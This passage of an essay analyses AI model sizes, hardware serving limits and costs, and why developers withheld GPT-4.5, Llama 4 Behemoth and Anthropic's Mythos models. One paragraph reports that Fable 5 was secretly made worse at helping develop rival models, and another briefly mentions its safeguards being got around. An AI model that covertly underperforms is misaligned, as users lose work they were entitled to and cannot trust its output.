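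Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easiest are about facts such as the capital of Portugal. The hardest are about little-known places and institutions from the database Wikidata, or require an obscure computer scientist's specialty and one of their papers or colleagues. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question went into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answered it and the third did not. The seventh tier was for questions that none of the six answered.

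In the first version of the study, a model gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and scored zero for declining to answer. Its overall score A was the average across the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132,

with N, here the total number of parameters, in billions. The line explained 92% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active ones, as one would expect if all the experts store facts. Li then ran the formula backward for closed models and got 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

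Using the formula backward, to estimate size from score, magnifies errors. A tenfold difference in size changes the score by only 14.7 percentage points, so a model that scores 5 points too high appears more than twice as large as it is. Any flaw in the scoring that affects small and large models differently will change the slope of the line, and the resulting error grows with distance from the models used to fit it.

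### The replication

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) reran Li's code and found such a flaw in the scoring. The code raised any negative tier score to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This mostly helped small models, which guess freely at hard questions and get them wrong. Without the floor, the average score of models under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The corrected line relating score to model size is nearly twice as steep, so a high score now implies a smaller model than it did before.

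They also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that at least two well-cited scientists share. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, between a sixth and a seventh of the original. The 90% interval ran from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Some of the open-weight models show how each version does when the answer is known:

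| Model | Published size | Li's first estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | unpublished | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The original method estimated Kimi K2.5 at three times its actual size, though Kimi K2.5 was one of the landmarks, which inflates its score. The corrected method's estimate was a third too low. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well than Li's, explaining about 82% of the variation. Benjamin and Lawrence took the size of the drop in the GPT-5.5 estimate as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion parameters as the model's true size. They did confirm that factual recall rises steadily with parameter count, and that recall at a given size has not improved over time.

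Li, replying as bojieli, largely agreed. He wrote that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days. He recalculated the result under twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, and his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". A good fit to the open models doesn't show which combination is right, since two that explained 91% and 88% of the variation gave estimates of 7.6 and 3.1 trillion.

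In a revised version of the paper, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and used 1,311 cleaned questions and 93 open models. The new estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and about 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Without a penalty, declining to answer counts the same as not knowing, so the method underestimates models that decline often. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion and Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8 rather than a smaller model. The reference set has only two sizes at or above a trillion parameters. Adding Kimi K3 would extend it to 2.8 trillion and reduce the extrapolation needed for the largest models.

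The revised scores also cast some doubt on Erdil's account of the shrinking. Li gives GPT-4 a score of 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond on the new line to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. The estimate for GPT-4 is a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil uses, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. The ratio between the two models is also much smaller, 1.6 instead of 9. These differences can't refute Erdil, because the estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The two methods would also disagree in this way if OpenAI had cut active parameters much more than total ones. The estimates also can't show whether his forecast for the next generation was right, since the intervals for GPT-5 extend both below and above 1.8 trillion.

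### What this means for rules based on size

Suppose a government placed special duties on models with more than 5 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 would be well above the line by Li's first estimate, well below it by the corrected one and just below it by the revised one. To enforce the rule on closed models, a regulator would have to require developers to report their parameter counts and have some way to check them. Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's published files, so without compulsory reporting the threshold would in practice apply mainly to developers who publish their weights.

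A rule that covered only published weights would avoid the enforcement problem, but lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold. If they wanted to set it at the size of the leading commercial models, they would find that figures for that size differ more than sixfold.

The same uncertainty affects predictions about who could run a closed model if its weights became public. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters takes up about 0.75 terabytes, which fits in the memory of some of the eight-chip servers that Nesov describes. A model with 9.7 trillion parameters takes up almost 5 terabytes and would need several such servers or one of the newer racks.

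## What "too large" means, and for whom

Someone who calls a model too large may mean that its weights do not fit in the memory of the machine at hand. A model can also fit and answer too slowly to be useful, or answer quickly at a price that its users will not pay. And a company can have a model that runs well and sells at a profit, but own too few machines to serve everyone who wants it. Which of these four problems comes first depends on who is asking. For Kimi K3, which no open-weight model exceeds in size, the answers look roughly like this:

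| Who wants to run Kimi K3 | Equipment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A gaming card with 32 gigabytes | The weights do not fit, and running them from a disk takes hours per answer |
| A university lab | An eight-chip H200 server with 1.1 terabytes | The weights do not fit |
| A company with one newer server | Eight chips with more than 2 terabytes | Each answer is expensive unless many employees use the model at once |
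| A cloud provider | Racks with 14 terabytes or more | It needs enough customers to keep the racks busy |
| Moonshot | Many servers | It has too few machines for the demand |

The equipment is only an example in each case, and some universities own racks.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3's published files total 1.56 terabytes, more than the 1.4 terabytes that its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill at 4 bits each. Based on the dimensions in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of the model, about 2.72 trillion of the parameters are in the experts. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, each expert weight takes 4 bits, and every group of 32 also shares a scaling factor. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total for the experts to 1.45 terabytes. Most of the parts that every token passes through are unquantized. These unquantized parts hold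 about 55 billion parameters, which take up the remaining 0.11 terabytes at 16 bits each.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 49 cards. A single card can hold a model about one ninetieth the size. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer that takes up 18 gigabytes, and it fits on the card with a 5-gigabyte helper model that speeds it up.

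An eight-chip H200 server, with 1.1 terabytes of memory, is also too small for Kimi K3, but two of them hold it with about 0.7 terabytes to spare. The copy of Moonshot's description on Dell's model hub lists one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips and has more than 2 terabytes. A GB200 rack, which links 72 chips into one scale-up system, has 14 terabytes, enough for nearly nine copies of the weights.

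Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters per token, which cuts its arithmetic by a factor of 27 but doesn't reduce its storage, because a machine that held only those parameters would almost immediately need others. In each layer, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. If it picked them all equally often, 84% of a layer's experts would have been used after 100 tokens and 99% after 256 tokens, or about half a page of text.

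In principle, a computer with too little memory for a model can still run it slowly from a large enough disk. The owner could keep the experts on a solid-state drive and fetch them as needed. Each token requires about 26 gigabytes of experts across all the layers, which takes 2.6 seconds to read at 10 gigabytes a second. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so a reply can easily run to 5,000 tokens, which would take more than three and a half hours. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would shorten this somewhat.

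The machine also has to hold working data for each request. Kimi K3 needs relatively little memory for this because the working data in 69 of its 93 layers stay the same size however long the text is, and only the other 24 layers store data for every token. It would need about 30 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, judging by its published dimensions, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 123 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Two H200 servers would have room for about twenty requests of the maximum length, a million tokens, or for many more short ones.

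### What slower memory costs

Meta designed its largest open-weight model of 2026 partly for desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters and recommends running the model on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. Bell (2026), in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*, reported that users would need 1 terabyte of memory, which is the combined total for the two machines. According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), the weights take more than 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 493 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 4 bits, one Mac would have about 19 gigabytes left, too little for the working data.

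Two of these computers cost about $44,600. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* prices one at $22,299 or more, including $15,500 for the memory upgrade. That upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the equivalent one did in 2025.

The Macs have a lot of memory for the price, but they read it slowly. For a single user, reading the active weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits the speed. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, which take up at least 21 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The Mac's M5 Ultra chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so it could produce at most 57 tokens a second.

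Sparse models suit this kind of machine well. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters that fits easily on one Mac. At 8 bits, the Mac must read 128 gigabytes for each token, which limits the speed to about 9 tokens a second. Muse Spark Open is six times larger but has a speed limit six times higher.

The second Mac adds memory but not necessarily speed. In the simplest arrangement, the first computer runs the first half of the layers and passes the result to the second, which runs the rest. Each sits idle while the other works on a given token, so together they read the model's weights no faster than one would. Splitting every layer across the computers lets them all read at once. Four Macs, which together cost about $89,000, could then in theory produce about 230 tokens a second, but Apple measured just over 36. Most of the difference probably comes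 from the time the computers spend exchanging partial results after each layer.

Data-center chips have much faster memory. One H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, and the eight in a server together read 38, which is 32 times as much as one Mac. The speeds at which models actually run differ less than memory speeds do. When Tom's Hardware ran a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on several desktop machines, a Mac Studio had much faster memory than a computer with Nvidia's small GB10 chip but produced tokens only 1.5 times as fast. The Mac did less well at reading the user's prompt, which depends mainly on arithmetic, and ranked between the GB10 machine and one with an AMD chip.

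Whether 36 tokens a second is too slow depends on the work. It is faster than most people read, so it is enough for conversation. A coding agent may write 50,000 tokens, most of which nobody reads, and writing them at that speed would take 23 minutes. Meta's tests included agents that fixed bugs and added features to an iPhone app while running entirely on the desktop machines, so some users may find the wait acceptable.

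### What an answer costs

A data center can make better use of its memory because it has many users. It processes many requests together in a batch, so each weight it reads is used for many of them. A modern AI chip can do roughly 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, so keeping the chip fully occupied requires using each weight for about 300 tokens per read. A sparse model leaves any given weight unused for most tokens, so the batch has to be larger in proportion to the sparsity. For Kimi K3, with a sparsity of 27x, that means around 8,000 requests at once.

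This helps explain why SemiAnalysis lists 64 or more chips as the recommended scale for Kimi K3. Sixty-four of the chips in a GB200 rack have about 12 terabytes of memory, nearly eight times what the weights fill. The operator can use the rest for the working data of a large batch.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a discount for input it has recently processed. A smaller operator would struggle to match that. Suppose a company rents two H200 servers at $3 per chip-hour, the rate Erdil assumed, and gets 50 tokens a second for one employee. It pays $48 an hour for 180,000 tokens, or $267 per million. About 18 employees would have to use the model at once, each getting 50 tokens a second, before the cost fell to Moonshot's output price.

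A person with four Macs is in a similar position. If they ran Muse Spark Open nonstop for three years at 36 tokens a second, they would pay about $26 per million output tokens for the computers, not counting electricity. At an hour a day, they would pay about $630. Hardware at home makes more sense for people who want privacy or control than for those who want cheap answers. Anyone else can use a hosting company, and Meta named seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on release day.

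An operator can also partly trade speed against cost. Putting fewer requests in each batch gives faster answers, but fewer customers then share the cost of reading the weights. If the operator accepts slower answers, it can spread that cost over more customers, until nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the arithmetic and each customer's own working data. Beyond that point, slower answers save almost nothing.

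### Too few machines

A model can pass all these tests and still be too large for the company that trained it, as Moonshot found when demand forced it to stop taking subscribers. Whether this happens depends as much on the number of users as on the number of parameters. In an earlier post on hardware, Nesov supposed that OpenAI and its smaller competitor xAI had each trained a model of about 6 trillion parameters by January 2026. With enough racks for its modest user base, xAI could offer the model at a reasonable speed and price. OpenAI, with far more users, would have to raise the price or limit each person's use.

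Nesov thought that a leading company needed many hundreds of megawatts of such systems. At 140 kilowatts per GB200 rack, 700 megawatts would power 5,000 racks, while a university that wants to study the same model needs only one rack. A cloud provider is also in an easier position than the developer, because it can stop accepting customers when its racks are full, while a company with hundreds of millions of existing users has to ration access or give them a smaller model.

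### The largest model a developer can serve

Even a company with thousands of racks has to decide how many of them one copy of a model may occupy. If the model is too large for a single rack, the company can split the layers across several, as with the two Macs, but every token then has to wait for each rack in turn. Nesov used this delay to estimate the largest model a developer could serve at 80 tokens a second.

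Let T be the time a rack's chips need to read their entire memory, which is 24 milliseconds for a GB200 rack. Nesov assumes that half the memory holds weights and the other half working data. With large batches, the chips read practically all the weights on every pass, because different requests use different experts. A request therefore waits T/2 at each rack for the weights. The working data add less, because each rack handles only a fraction of the requests at any moment. Over the whole sequence they add another T/2, however many racks there are. For N racks,

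time per pass = (N + 1) × T/2.

The time allowed depends on how many tokens each pass produces. Many operators use a small helper model, or an extra part of the main one, to guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks all at once. Nesov assumes this triples the speed. At 80 tokens a second, a pass can then take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. Two GB200 racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so two is the maximum. They have 27.6 terabytes of memory, half of which is available for weights. At half a byte per parameter, that is 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

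This is an upper limit because it leaves out network and arithmetic delays, and Nesov expects the actual speed to be closer to 60 tokens a second. It also assumes exactly 4 bits per weight. Nvidia's 4-bit format takes about 4.5 with scaling factors, which lowers the limit to between 24 and 25 trillion parameters. The tripling of speed matters even more. Without it, the two racks would produce only 28 tokens a second, and SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot's published configuration for Kimi K3 has no built-in way to predict several tokens at once. But a developer who accepts 40 tokens a second instead of 80 could use five racks and serve a model with 69 trillion parameters.

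One commenter questioned whether the memory of a single system is much of a constraint. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model describes a standard setup of 320 chips in 40 servers, with the experts distributed among them, so the company was already working efficiently across system boundaries. Nesov accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would work well for the largest models, because data would have to cross the slower network between systems twice in every layer and the delays would add up. DeepSeek's experience shows that a model can exceed his limit if its engineers keep those delays short.

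Nesov repeats the calculation for later systems and compares the results with the model sizes he forecast from training budgets:

| Year | Nvidia system | Memory per system | Most systems in sequence | Largest model it can serve | Size the training budget calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 terabytes | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 terabytes | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
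| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 terabytes | 2 | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 terabytes | 1 | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 terabytes | 4 | 83 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 110 terabytes | 4 | 442 trillion | 240 trillion |

More memory does not always raise the limit, because reading it takes time. The GB300 rack holds more than the GB200 rack, but its memory takes 36 milliseconds to read, which leaves no time to read a second rack. The Rubin rack holds about as much as the GB300 rack, but its memory can be read almost three times as fast, so a developer can use four racks.

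Developers were most constrained in 2024, when the best model for the available training compute would have been about four times too large for that year's servers. That adds a hardware reason to Erdil's explanation of why models shrank. The constraint eased once GB200 racks became plentiful. The size estimates up to 2027 assume 8x sparsity, and models with 30x sparsity would still have been slightly too large for the racks of 2027. Nesov expects that from 2028 through 2031 the racks will have room for even the sparser models, and training compute will be the limit instead.

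The 2028 figure depends on Nvidia delivering the Rubin Ultra racks on time, and another commenter mentioned a report that they would be late. If developers had only the 2027 Rubin racks, a 240-trillion-parameter model would be far above the limit of 83 trillion. But the 8x-sparsity version of the 2028 model, with 75 trillion, would just fit, so a delay might lead developers to build less sparse models rather than keep their best ones to themselves. Companies that use Google's chips depend less on Nvidia's schedule. The smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips, which Anthropic also uses, has 50 terabytes of memory.

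If Nesov is right, models will not become too large for their own developers to offer, but the largest will be too large for most people to run themselves. At 4 bits, the 2028 model would fill 120 terabytes, the combined memory of 235 of Apple's largest Mac Studios, which would cost more than $5 million. A developer could hold it in three racks and sell access to anyone.

### A price for 2028

The developer's remaining obstacle is whether customers would pay. Nesov estimates that the 240-trillion-parameter model might sell for $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. He starts from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, and assumes it is the model he forecast for 2026, with 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model has 7.9 trillion, so each token takes about 6 times as much arithmetic. A Rubin chip does 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations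 per second as the chips in a GB200 rack, and an hour of its time costs about 1.9 times as much, including the data center, so a dollar buys about 1.8 times as many operations. Nesov therefore multiplies the current price by 6/1.8, or about 3.3.

Nearly every step in the estimate is a guess. Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos 5. Nesov also assumes that Rubin Ultra racks cost about as much per chip as ordinary Rubin racks, and that the developer adjusts the maximum length of text to keep output at five times the price of input. Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. He thinks more than 70% of the current price may be profit before other expenses. If the same were true in 2028, the model would cost less than $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens to run, and competition could then bring the price down considerably.

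The total number of parameters determines how many racks the developer needs for one copy of the model, but it has little effect on the cost of a token if each batch has enough users. That cost then depends mostly on the active parameters and the working data. Nesov's price is far below Erdil's estimate of $3,000 per million output tokens for a model of 100 trillion parameters. Nesov's model is more than twice as large, but it uses only a thirtieth of its parameters for each token and runs on chips two generations newer than those available when Erdil wrote.

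At the forecast prices of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, a task that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would cost about $5, compared with 45 cents for Kimi K3 at Moonshot's prices. That is too much for a free chatbot or for most casual questions, but a law firm or an engineering team might pay it many times a day. The forecast output price is less than three times what customers paid for the original GPT-4's output in 2023.

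## Withheld for cost or withheld for danger

A developer that could run a model at a profit may still keep it from the public. It may think the model is dangerous, be disappointed with it, or expect to gain more by using it privately than by selling it. Outsiders see only that the developer isn't offering the model, and hear whatever reason it chooses to give.

### Telling the reasons apart

Cost and danger are hard to separate as reasons for withholding a model because a larger model is usually both more expensive to run and more capable, including at harmful tasks. Companies also keep most of the relevant facts secret, such as the number of parameters, the cost of producing a token and how many of their chips are idle. They care which reason people believe, because calling a model too dangerous advertises its power, while admitting that an expensive training run went badly could worry investors.

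What the company does later can help to distinguish the two:

| Evidence | If cost was the reason | If danger was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Later prices | Access widens once the model is cheaper to run | A lower price alone does not widen access |
| Early access | Goes to the customers who will pay most | Goes to people who can reduce the harm, perhaps at a discount |
| Safeguards | The public version needs no new ones | The public version has new ones, and the version without them stays restricted |
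| Spare compute | The developer has little, and release follows new capacity | The developer waits even though it has enough |

If the model disappointed the developer, the developer is likely to drop it or replace it with something cheaper. If the model was more valuable kept secret, the developer will probably keep using it internally even after solving any cost and safety problems.

None of this is conclusive, partly because a company can have more than one reason to withhold a model. If it is waiting for both cheaper hardware and better safeguards, it will release the model when it has both, and the release date will show only which came last.

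### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The output price was two and a half times GPT-4's original output price. OpenAI described the model as very large and warned that it might stop offering it through the API. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run such models. Subscribers paying $20 a month got access about a week after those paying $200.

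In April OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July. It said GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed GPT-4.5 on many important tasks and was faster and much cheaper. Some paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5 after its removal from the API.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 too dangerous to sell. Cost and a shortage of machines clearly contributed to its withdrawal, but so did its poor value for customers, who could get similar answers from GPT-4.1 for about a nineteenth of the output price. If GPT-4.5 had been far better than GPT-4.1, some customers would presumably have kept paying for it. Of the three cases, GPT-4.5 best supports the claim that size keeps models from the public, yet anyone willing to pay could use it through the API for more than four months.

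### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta used it as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and published Maverick's weights.

A teacher can be worth its cost even if it has no users, because the developer can offer the cheaper student instead. This is probably the most plausible way for size to keep a model internal. But Meta had presented Behemoth as a model it meant to release. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. It also reported that leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth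 and developing a closed model instead. Meta appears never to have released Behemoth, and its later Muse Spark Open has less than half as many parameters.

Running costs do not explain well why Meta withheld Behemoth. Meta usually published the weights of its Llama models, which leaves much of the running cost to whoever downloads them. Behemoth also needed about 30% less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already published. It would have needed far more memory, but hosting companies could have provided that. Press accounts, which rely on unnamed insiders, suggest instead that Meta was disappointed with the model and then changed its strategy. Behemoth is therefore weak evidence that size alone keeps a model private.

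### Claude Mythos Preview and the leaked draft

The evidence about Mythos is more mixed. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible. In it, Anthropic described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than Opus, and said the new model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The blog Virtual Uncle quotes the draft's description of the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and adds that Anthropic planned to make it more efficient before a broader launch.

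Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune that the leaked files were early drafts. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, published on iter.ca, reports that the text retrieved from Anthropic's publishing system was last edited by the company on 13 March. The draft discussed the model's cost and also gave the risk of cyberattacks as the reason for starting with organizations that could use the model for defense. Anthropic had therefore written down both explanations before anyone accused it of hiding a shortage of computers.

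In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 Project Glasswing partners and about 40 other organizations. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, attributed the restriction to what the model could do in cyberattacks. LLM Stats notes that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic used its judgment, so outsiders have no published threshold to check the decision against.

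### Whether Anthropic had the computers

Critics linked the cost of Mythos to signs that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its services online as demand grew. OpenAI told investors in April that compute limits might have affected the decision to restrict Mythos, citing a suggestion by the analyst Ben Thompson. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and had an interest in making this argument. It put its own computing capacity for 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, a gap that seems too small to explain why only one of them could sell its best model. The outages are better evidence because they suggest that Anthropic had little capacity to spare.

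The US government had similar doubts. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organizations that already had access. They worried about security and also believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint."

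That reply is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the spokesperson was answering a report about expanding access to some 120 organizations. A company could easily have enough machines for that and still be unable to serve millions of subscribers. A week later, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that suspicions of a capacity shortage had grown, although Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety.

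### The evidence of danger

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes how Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer remotely. The search took 1,000 runs and $20,000 of computing, which shows that a high price would not have kept serious attackers away. In *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported figures that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in May: an earlier model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mythos had found almost 300. Amodei also said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands across all software and that developers had fixed only a small fraction of them.

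Lichtenberg also mentioned that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, did almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of carrying out a complete cyberattack. This makes it less clear how much protection the restriction still offered in May. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive in April, since the company could have been sincere and still overestimated its lead.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a skeptical article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, compared the restriction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, when the company promoted the model's abilities while warning about them. The comparison suggests that talk of danger can be good publicity. But GPT-2 was small enough to run on a laptop, so its case shows that a company may withhold a model on grounds of danger even when cost is no obstacle.

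Anthropic's choice of early users partly supports its account. The company selected organizations that could find and repair flaws in important software, and gave them $100 million in credits, or nearly $2 million each if divided equally. If its main concern had been saving compute, it would have had less reason to give so much away. But large organizations that try a model first may become its best customers.

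### The same model with and without safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of an upgraded model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved users, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, went on general sale. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Nolan (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

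Quartz (2026) described the new price as a significant reduction from that of Mythos Preview. Prices have fallen once more since then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5* and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who can use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organizations | $25 / $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Approved users | $10 / $50 |
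| Claude Fable 5 | June | General public | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Approved users | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | General public | $8 / $40 |

The 60% price cut in June is limited evidence that Preview was withheld for cost. General sale began as soon as the price came down, but the cut came with a new version, so it does not show what Preview cost to run. Anthropic may have made the model more efficient, moved it to better hardware or accepted a smaller profit. It may also have set the earlier price high to discourage partners from wasting a scarce resource.

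The earlier price, $125 per million output tokens for Preview, did not rule out a public sale either, since OpenAI had charged more for GPT-4.5. If Nesov's guess that profit makes up over 70% of the price of Mythos 5 is right, a million output tokens cost Anthropic less than $15 to produce. Anthropic could have sold Preview at $125 without losing money even if it cost eight times as much to run.

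Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same price and need nearly the same hardware, but Anthropic sold only Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to the general public. Cost can't explain that difference. The 5.2 versions also have identical prices, and Mythos 5.2 is still available only to approved users.

This doesn't settle why Anthropic had no public version in April. It may have needed the same two months to finish the safeguards and to find enough computers. By early May, it had agreed a compute deal with SpaceX. Capacity did affect how Anthropic introduced Fable 5. Quartz reported that the company expected high demand and would give subscribers access in stages, and *The Batch*, in *Behold Mythos!*, noted that subscribers might have to pay separately for usage after 23 June.

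An expensive model causes the most trouble when it is sold by subscription. Customers who pay by the token cover the cost of heavy use, but those on a flat monthly plan do not. Thompson's Stratechery essay *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 plan bought $8,000 worth of Claude tokens at list prices. Anthropic might therefore have been able to sell Mythos by the token well before it could afford to include it in every subscription.

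### Competition and the government

Thompson, whose suggestion about compute OpenAI had passed on to investors, wrote in June that he could accept that the cautious rollout was justified, but he still thought Anthropic's safety policies suited its business remarkably well. Fable 5 also refused some requests that could help competitors copy the model by distillation. At launch, Anthropic secretly made it worse at helping develop other leading language models. The company estimated that this restriction would affect 0.03% of its traffic and justified it as a way to avoid speeding up less careful developers. After protests, it began telling users when the restriction applied.

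According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June for stronger cyber safeguards. He said this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company against a critic, and the sacrifice was only partial, since Anthropic was using an early version internally from 24 February. But a company that mainly wanted to keep the model's benefits to itself would hardly have put it on general sale in June.

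Soon after that sale began, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, but argued that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the public could again use a model of this class, Fable 5.1, at the June price.

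Danger is therefore the best explanation for why Anthropic restricts the version without safeguards. Cost or a shortage of machines may have helped delay a safer version, but Anthropic offered one about two months after announcing Preview. Mythos shows that a model can reach the public within months even if it is larger than its developer's previous flagship and expensive by the developer's own account.

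## How long size keeps the public out

A model's size keeps people from getting its abilities on their own computers only until a smaller model can do the same work or the hardware gets cheap enough. In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 31% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. It has 32 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and fits on one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI, which collected these scores, concluded that people can get the abilities of the most advanced models at home in under a year. But test scores don't cover everything a large model can do, and some of its abilities may be much harder to reproduce in a smaller one.

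### Smaller models and better chips

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also distilled the model into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists their scores on two mathematics tests, of which AIME is the harder, and on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Total parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
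| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of R1's storage and retains most of its benchmark performance. The smallest student still solves 84% of the MATH problems, but on GPQA Diamond it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

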